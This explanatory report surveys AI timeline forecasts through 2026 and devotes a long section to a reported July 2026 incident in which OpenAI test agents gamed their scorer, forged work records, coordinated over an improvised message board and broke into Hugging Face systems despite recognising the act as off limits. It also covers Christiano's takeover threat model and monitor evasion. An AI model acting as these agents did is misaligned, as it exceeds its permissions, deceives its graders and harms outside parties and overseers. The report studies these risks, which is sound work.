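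A new version of the model in December 2025 gave later dates. 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported its headline dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. A reader commenting on the announcement gave a different reason, that the model now assumed less help from AI in the years before full automation. One of the authors replied on the AI Futures Project blog that he was eager for real data on that question, and that his own forecast had shifted less, from 2027 to 2029.

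Critics had already taken the later dates as an admission of failure. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, and that the scenario had always been fiction. According to the Longterm Wiki summary of the authors' reply, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The medians had still moved later, by about two years in Lifland's case, mostly because the model had changed.

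In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's version 1.1, added newly tested models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

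On a plain exponential trend, lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured soon afterwards, was about nine doublings short of a one-year horizon at 80% success. Shortening each of those doublings by a month and a half brings the forecast forward by about 14 months. So most of the shift came from faster measured growth, but nearly a third came from a new opinion about the threshold, which no test result could confirm. Lifland kept his threshold, and his forecast still moved by about a year and a half.

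The August update moved Kokotajlo's median forward by several more months. Its ranges are more informative than its medians. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Although the two men use the same model and data, their early dates differ by five months and their late dates by forty years. Lifland lengthens the model's timelines to allow for mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. He did the same in 2025, when the model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030. By August 2026, he thought 2030 had been the better guess.

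### The November extrapolations

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same kind of quantity had scored worst in February. AI had certainly become more useful in the meantime, but such a large change also shows how poorly anyone had been able to measure AI's contribution.

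Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, an acceleration of that size by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The authors therefore also tried simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
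| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four could be too late because they leave out any further acceleration that more capable AI would cause. Davidson's model includes this acceleration but assumes that software improvements alone can keep the feedback going, which is disputed. Under that assumption, it predicts superintelligence in about a year.

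The agreement among these methods is less impressive because most of them use figures from inside Anthropic, including staff surveys that METR considers very weak evidence and ratings that Anthropic's own models produced. If those figures are too high, several of the dates are too early.

The last row needs the most caution. The forecasters ran the full model many times with different settings, discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 runs in 100 had reached that much acceleration. The surviving runs also tend to share other assumptions, such as that AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026. If the model was wrong about the acceleration, the few runs that reached it may have done so because of assumptions that are false. When the forecasters required a much smaller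 contribution from AI in May, 1.2 times instead of 1.7, the predicted date moved later.

The forecasters' final estimates were less extreme than their own model's. They all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became about three years earlier. They said they had written quickly and might have made mistakes, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

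The size of AI's contribution is probably the weakest support for that conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be a speed-up of 1.24 times, within the range that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before the report. A forecaster who thinks the true speed-up is near the low end has no reason to change their forecast by three years.

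Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, accepted most of METR's findings but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought the forecasters should have revised their forecast months earlier, since the companies had been publicly describing the same acceleration. The Project's members had given such statements only a little weight in April because many other researchers expected slower progress.

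### The same year, other forecasts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters, who gave much later dates for AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median forecast was 2050. The superforecasters' was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

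Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The institute counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel would agree that it exists. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the median without the assumption of arrival by 2100 is later than 2050. The panel also answered months before that autumn's mathematical results and METR's study.

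Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, falls between the two groups. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reported Metaculus's forecast early in 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In late July, Metaculus's own list gave a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests.

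Alexander's forecast shows how much people who worked on the same scenario can differ. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thought there was an even chance that AI would then take less than ten years to go from being able to do those jobs to actually doing half of them. This delay is a poor guide to when AI could escape control, because an AI can be dangerous without being widely adopted.

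Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and didn't define AGI. Without a definition, the prediction can't be compared with the other forecasts, and it is hard to see how Benaich could score it, as he does with his predictions every year. The previous year's ten produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

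### Too slow, then perhaps too fast

Ajeya Cotra has been publishing AI forecasts since 2020, and has mostly had to move them earlier. Her first major forecast estimated how much computing power AGI would need, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. It centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her premises have held up, including her guesses about how much computing power AGI would need, although the original forecast now looks about twenty years too late. If those guesses were reasonable, she most likely underestimated how fast the industry would approach that level of computing power.

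Her forecasts for 2026 also looked too low at first. In January she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by December, but after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours. She argued that long projects break down into shorter pieces. Debugging one failed test takes an hour and can't usefully be shared, whereas a year-long software project is mostly a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length, with some agents managing the others.

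Her February correction may have gone slightly too far. In September, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly 85 hours by the end of December. That is well above her January forecast and somewhat below her February one, though METR's new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated, with no human researchers needed, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was too high, and she briefly agreed, but she changed her mind because of Opus 4.6. No company had announced full automation by the end of November. That doesn't count against her, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than by the end of 2026, because AI still seemed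 worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many more forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders said "six months", readers would have done well to expect six to 18 months.

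| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion, at Anthropic |

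Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though its authors had said they expected slower progress. His own biggest mistake came from not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

But most of the slow forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Their underestimates of test scores are therefore only a moderate reason to distrust the FRI panel's 2050 forecast for AGI, because the panel defines AGI in terms of real work. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Naam, however, thinks *AI 2027* greatly overestimated how long a task AI can complete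 in real research.

### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters disagree less about present abilities than the arguments over each new model suggest. In the formula for coding speed-up, an estimate that AI makes engineers 1.2 times as fast gives a date only a year later than an estimate that it doubles their speed. Even an estimate of 1.1 times adds just 17 months. Disagreement about present abilities could therefore explain why one forecast says 2028 and another says 2029 or 2030, but not, by itself, why another says 2050.

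Differences in definition explain more of the gap between forecasts. Metaculus's forecast for its harder question is four years later than for its easier one. The FRI's definition covers work in law, medicine and management as well as coding, and includes a limit on cost, so someone could consistently expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI much later. But if automated researchers improve AI's other skills as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, the two milestones would be only a year or two apart, so anyone who expects a gap of twenty years also doubts that feedback loop.

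The rest depends on whether the trend will continue and what it is leading to. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed on the milestone, the data and the structure of the model. Their medians were still more than two years apart because they chose different settings and Lifland allowed more for errors in the model. METR's report brought their forecasts closer, which a higher benchmark score would hardly have done, by giving them evidence that the feedback was stronger than both had estimated.

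The coming year will test the November forecast better than most years would, though imperfectly. Outsiders would have to infer whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone. The forecast also holds only if nobody deliberately slows development, and the forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause, which would leave their prediction about 2027 untested.

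## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the loss-of-control scenario

Even if we knew when superintelligence would arrive, we wouldn't know whether or when people will lose control of AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, though the agents were well short of superintelligence.

Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for several days, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the incident as a loss of control. The break-in doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control without excessive losses.

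### Five conditions

For AI to take control in the stronger sense, five conditions have to hold at the same time.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the AI can carry out every step it needs, even when people resist | It completes those steps in realistic conditions | It fails at a necessary step despite good tools and many attempts |
| Propensity: it acts against instructions when it has a choice | It goes ahead after recognising that an action is off limits | It stops once it recognises this |
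| Access: it can affect real systems outside its test | It obtains working connections, passwords or money | Barriers hold when it tries to get past them |
| Failure of oversight: people don't notice in time or can't stop it | It gets what it wants before anyone steps in | People detect and halt it first |
| Irreversibility: people can't restore control at a bearable cost | Copies of the AI or its changes survive their response | They shut it down and repair the systems |

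Strong evidence for some of the conditions may hardly change the overall risk. Suppose someone thinks that, given the ones before it, each of the first four conditions is 90% likely and the last is 1% likely. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a risk of about 0.66%. If an incident proved the first four, the risk would rise only to 1%.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code, or "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show everything the models could do.

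On 8 July the company began launching tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. While those agents looked for another way to pass, they discovered they could leave messages for other agents.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had joined an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

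The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right flags without exploiting the flaws. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. The later investigation concluded that understanding the scorer was their main motive, although at the end of July Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for the answers to the test.

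They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. According to Dubach, Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions in its report. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | During training, agents begin finding and answering one another's notes |
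| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
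| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. It had already reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

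### What the agents were able to do

The incident is strong evidence of AI ability in one field, hacking, because agents broke into a technology company's working systems without a person directing them. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability, so a low score on such a test is little reassurance that a model can't hack well.

The agents achieved more together than they could have alone. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent out hundreds of assignments, and others that recruited agents with little time left and used them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The group gained information from these experiments that no single agent could have obtained, even with much more time. METR's time horizon can miss an ability that appears only when hundreds of agents work together.

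The agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. By 13 July they still hadn't found a way to change records of what they had done. Many security professionals blame the break-in on missing precautions and don't regard it as a new milestone in AI hacking.

Taking over a government would require much more than hacking. The incident didn't test whether AI can win political support, earn large sums or operate weapons against people who fight back. It also didn't test whether the agents could keep running without OpenAI's computers. All the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by the morning of 12 July because their test runs had ended.

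An AI would have to copy itself to another machine to keep running after its test ended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied self-replication in controlled environments by dividing it into separate abilities, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. In early 2025, models could rent cloud computers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long.

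A 60% success rate on the parts can mean a much lower chance of completing the whole. If self-replication took four steps and each succeeded 60% of the time independently, the full sequence would work about 13% of the time. At 90% per step, it would work about 66% of the time. Real agents can improve these odds by retrying failed steps, but a single step they can't do at all would stop them. The rise from 5% to 60% is good evidence that this barrier is weakening, but we can't predict from it when the barrier will be gone.

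### They knew it was off limits

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon joined it. They thought the research into cheating would be useful to all of them, and they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused.

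An AI can meet the propensity condition by acting against its instructions, even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The 90% figure does not describe ordinary use. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000 agents, 1,200 would be 6% of them, and the agents that found the board mostly had impossible tasks. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be unusually persistent. It had also trained the model during the weeks when agents could already exchange notes and reach the internet, so the model may have learned that doing these things helped it succeed.

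Investigators found nothing like an ambition to rule people in the reasoning they read. When agents discussed changing their records, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not humans. We can't tell from the incident how much further they would have gone if that had helped them pass. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations should cover this question and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Finding out how far agents would go would require new experiments in which they have the chance to do something worse.

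The causes of such incidents can be hard to trace. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller one, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't sure.

### Who noticed, and when

The agents had access to real systems, although OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Strangers were partly at fault for leaving working passwords exposed on the public internet. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is only limited reassurance, because a company has its newest models before the public does and may test them with safeguards switched off.

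Oversight failed for much longer than the attack lasted. Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious, and containment came 23 days after the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tools had worked, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders hadn't understood what the message board meant, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

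The agents' activity fell sharply before Hugging Face shut them out, because many test runs had ended and the agents had found little useful information about the scorer. The end of the attack therefore isn't good evidence that people can stop such agents. We don't know how the two companies would have coped if the agents had continued and tried to keep their access.

The agents were poor at hiding what they did. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their records, but only about 7% of the transcripts contained successful forgeries, all of them small. The agents also did not try to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could read what they had planned. Companies could catch similar behaviour earlier by monitoring agents' reasoning as they work.

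The last condition, irreversibility, was not met. Hugging Face removed the intruders, and OpenAI contained its agents and rebuilt its defences. OpenAI had to shut down a training system and restrict its researchers' work, but both companies recovered.

Agents also took over part of OpenAI's own research systems, which Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the takeover, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how much control its agents gained and how hard that control was to take back.

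### What one incident says about timing

The break-in makes it more plausible that people could lose control of AI before superintelligence arrives, because hacking skill and weak defences were enough to get the agents as far as they did. A forecast of superintelligence in 2035 would therefore not guarantee that people will keep control until then.

The break-in doesn't imply that a takeover is near. To estimate from such incidents when one might happen, we would need to know how often they occur and what fraction become irreversible. With ten incidents a year, the yearly risk of an irreversible one is about 1% if one in a thousand becomes irreversible, but about 65% if one in ten does.

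Contained incidents are weak evidence about which figure is right. Ten in a row would all be contained 99% of the time under the first figure and 35% of the time under the second, so seeing this happen should multiply the odds in favor of the safer figure by only about 2.8. The share of incidents that become irreversible would also change as models and safeguards improve, so even a long record from 2026 might be a bad guide to 2028.

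Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, shows how the incident could still change an informed person's mind. Before helping to investigate, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that the test had put them in a team. She didn't expect 1,200 supposedly isolated agents to organise themselves. Someone who thought such large-scale cooperation was years away should now think a loss of control could come sooner, though we can't tell from the incident how much sooner.

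### Christiano's case for 6 to 12 months

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 predicted that AI's effects would build up over several years, now thinks there is a meaningful risk of takeover within 6 to 12 months. He made the case in three lectures and an interview in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking only for himself.

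He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, as people are now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

He thinks that if AI takes over AI research, ten years of progress might happen in one. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. He expects something similar in machine learning, although experiments there are messier and need more computing power. His other main reason for expecting faster progress is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

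He then argues that training models to get high scores increasingly teaches them to cheat, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A sufficiently capable model with a very hard task might find that its best option was to seize the system that grades it, and then to stop people from taking it back. Christiano and Wiblin say the July incident followed almost the same course a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Christiano thinks that with a far stronger model, humanity might find it hard to recover.

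Finally, he doubts that companies would notice the danger and slow down in time. Their security is weak enough that a rival could steal a powerful model or the methods for making one, and the rival might not slow down at all. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take 6 to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

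In the interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. In the lectures, he compared the risk from building AI as fast and as easily as possible to a coin flip.

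These numbers roughly fit together. If there is a one-third chance of superintelligence and takeover follows half the time, the risk is about 17%. This is only a rough check, because the coin flip wasn't a forecast for a single year. Someone who gives superintelligence a 3% chance within a year, but otherwise agrees with Christiano about the danger, gets 1.5%. Most of the urgency therefore comes from his forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the July incident adds little support for that forecast.

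Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind his estimates and no comparable events to consult. The window is also loose, since BetaKit quotes him as saying six to 18 months in his second lecture. He believes his main forecasting error has been to expect slower progress than occurred, which is some reason to take him seriously but doesn't show that his new forecast is right.

The step from cheating on a test to taking over is the easiest to dispute. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) accepts that the step is possible but lists several ways it might not happen. The AI might stop once it had its high score, or decide that taking over wasn't worth the risk. People might also notice before the damage became irreversible. Some chance that none of these happens is enough to justify worry, but Christiano's 10% estimate requires a substantial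 chance.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that keeping control of AI depends less on how capable it is than on how people deploy and manage it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

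In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply this view to the July break-in. They distinguish alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) from control (limiting and monitoring what it can do, whatever its goals). They think extra money would achieve more if spent on control, because control methods already available at the time would have prevented the attack.

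Kapoor and Narayanan consider the problem unsolved. More capable agents will require better controls, and companies have to use those controls. They therefore want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how the companies govern themselves. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is automatically a catastrophe. They prefer to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

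They acknowledge that the incident exposed weaknesses in their original position. They had focused on the risks of widely deployed AI, but these agents did their damage during testing. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at a single skill such as hacking.

Christiano also worries about weak security and poor governance, so he disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan less about the present than their conclusions suggest. They mainly disagree about whether controls can improve as fast as the models. New laws and company standards usually take years. If AI makes ten years' worth of progress in 2027 alone, Kapoor and Narayanan could be right about the remedy, but it would still come too late. If progress is slower, or better controls work on much stronger systems, companies could prevent a takeover even without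 solving alignment.

The two sides also draw different lessons from the discovery of the July attack. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as support for their view that progress will be gradual enough for people to discover failures while they are still small. These agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reaction was fierce. Cotra calls the attack a major warning, and possibly the last one we get, because stronger agents could hide what they are doing. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests gives her concern some support.

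## How public explanations of AI progress go out of date

Narayanan and Kapoor study AI for a living, yet they had to amend their 2025 essay after little more than a year. Most people learn about AI from explanations that nobody amends, such as magazine articles, books and charts shared online. An explanation that was accurate when it was written can be badly wrong by the time someone reads it, and readers can't tell unless the author gives dates for the facts.

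### How fast a figure ages

Figures for the best AI of the day go out of date sooner than definitions or descriptions of how a test works, which can stay useful for years. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its value *m* months after publication is 2^(*m*/*d*) times the published figure. The table applies this formula to time horizons, using METR's latest doubling time and the older one of seven months.

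| Age of the figure | True value, doubling every 3.6 months | True value, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times the printed one | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times | 11 times |

An estimate of what AI can do may be off by a factor of three by the time a book containing it is published. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, submitted the draft of his book *Co-Existence* in April 2026. In One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, he writes that AI could then do 17 hours of human work. By the time the book came out about six months later, the same trend would have reached 54 hours. Mollick had expected something like this, so he left out news and model releases and wrote about trends, such as the shift from chatbots to agents,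 and about the skills that people still contribute.

The table applies only to quantities that grow exponentially. Epoch's index instead rises by about 14 points a year, so a year-old score is about 14 points too low. A sentence such as "AI can't solve research-level mathematics problems" can be true for years and then become false in a week.

For the first few months, a time horizon estimate's age matters less than its original uncertainty. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the chart put the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and said it was larger for the latest models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate takes that long to become out of date by a factor of two.

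### The most misunderstood graph in AI

In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* called METR's time-horizon chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. By then the chart had spread far beyond researchers. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors checking it for signs that the boom was speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing to beat one another's scores.

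The article singled out the belief that the hours on the chart are how long an AI can work by itself, when they are how long the task takes a person. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, still made this mistake in 2026, after the correction, presenting the chart as a record of how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes. It also said that some systems can now stay on track for "nearly an hour", which was roughly true of the best model in early 2025 but out of date by 2026.

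Sydney Von Arx of METR also told the magazine that people were overinterpreting the chart in several ways (Thompson, 2026, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*). METR's January note lists some of these misreadings.

- **Precision.** The note gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
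- **Other kinds of work.** Horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using it. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes.
- **Delegation.** A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
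- **Automation.** Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many people also took METR's study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. According to the January note, a very long horizon is hard to interpret because METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person. They can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole job alone. The note adds that one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how sharply the growth of time horizons speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

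All these warnings were still valid when *MIT Technology Review* returned to the chart on 20 November, but the facts around them had changed a great deal.

| Early 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The longest measured horizon was about six hours (GPT-5.2) | GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week |
| No task in METR's set took a person more than 30 hours | The new set had tasks that would take far longer |
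| A program scored every task | METR's staff scored some tasks that need judgment |
| METR's January note expected AI to reach month-long tasks in 2030 | At the latest rate, AI would reach them in the first half of 2027 |

The last row shows how a careful correction can mislead. The note endorsed the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, which gave the date of 2030. It also mentioned that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. Both figures were accurate, but anyone who remembered only the first had the slower forecast.

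Later accounts can also misreport earlier ones. Newsroom America, summarizing the November article, wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and the four-month figure came from later data. Readers of that summary wouldn't know that measured growth had sped up since the first version, which is one of the most important facts about the trend.

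### A yearly report that couldn't wait a year

Governments, like newspaper readers, can get explanations of AI that are already out of date. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence by about a hundred experts, backed by some thirty countries. They finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were well above any earlier model's on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Before the report came out in January 2025, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note describing these results and saying that the risks might be greater than the main text suggested.

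A review of this size takes months because the experts have to agree on wording and governments comment on drafts. In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions, saying that AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year.

The first update, on capabilities, attributed the year's gains in mathematics, coding and independent work mainly to new training methods and to models that spend longer on each answer, rather than to larger models. It also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies were now acting on a risk that the January edition had mostly discussed as a possibility. A second update, in November, covered safeguards and found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled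 in 2025.

Updates can't keep the main edition's figures current. In the February 2026 edition, the experts wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about six times as long. Going by the table above, the figure would have less than doubled in three months. The increase was larger partly because the edition relied on evidence from 2025, and partly because METR had changed its tasks and Mythos Preview was an unusually large step.

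Its broader finding, that abilities vary greatly by task, held up much better than the half-hour figure, but people who write about such reports tend to quote the numbers.

### A book and its web pages

Yudkowsky and Soares split *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into a printed book and an online supplement. In the book, published in September 2025, they present their argument about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's. They use the supplement to answer readers' questions chapter by chapter, and can include facts there that would soon make a printed book out of date.

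The supplement's page on obstacles to superintelligence puts dates on such facts. One paragraph begins "As of July 2025" and describes AI systems as struggling with long-term memory and consistent planning, for instance when they play Pokémon. The date keeps that sentence from becoming false as AI improves, which can happen to a claim like "AI struggles with video games". The page's conclusion rests on researchers' record of overcoming obstacles rather than on this example. According to a note on the page, private investment in AI was also more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

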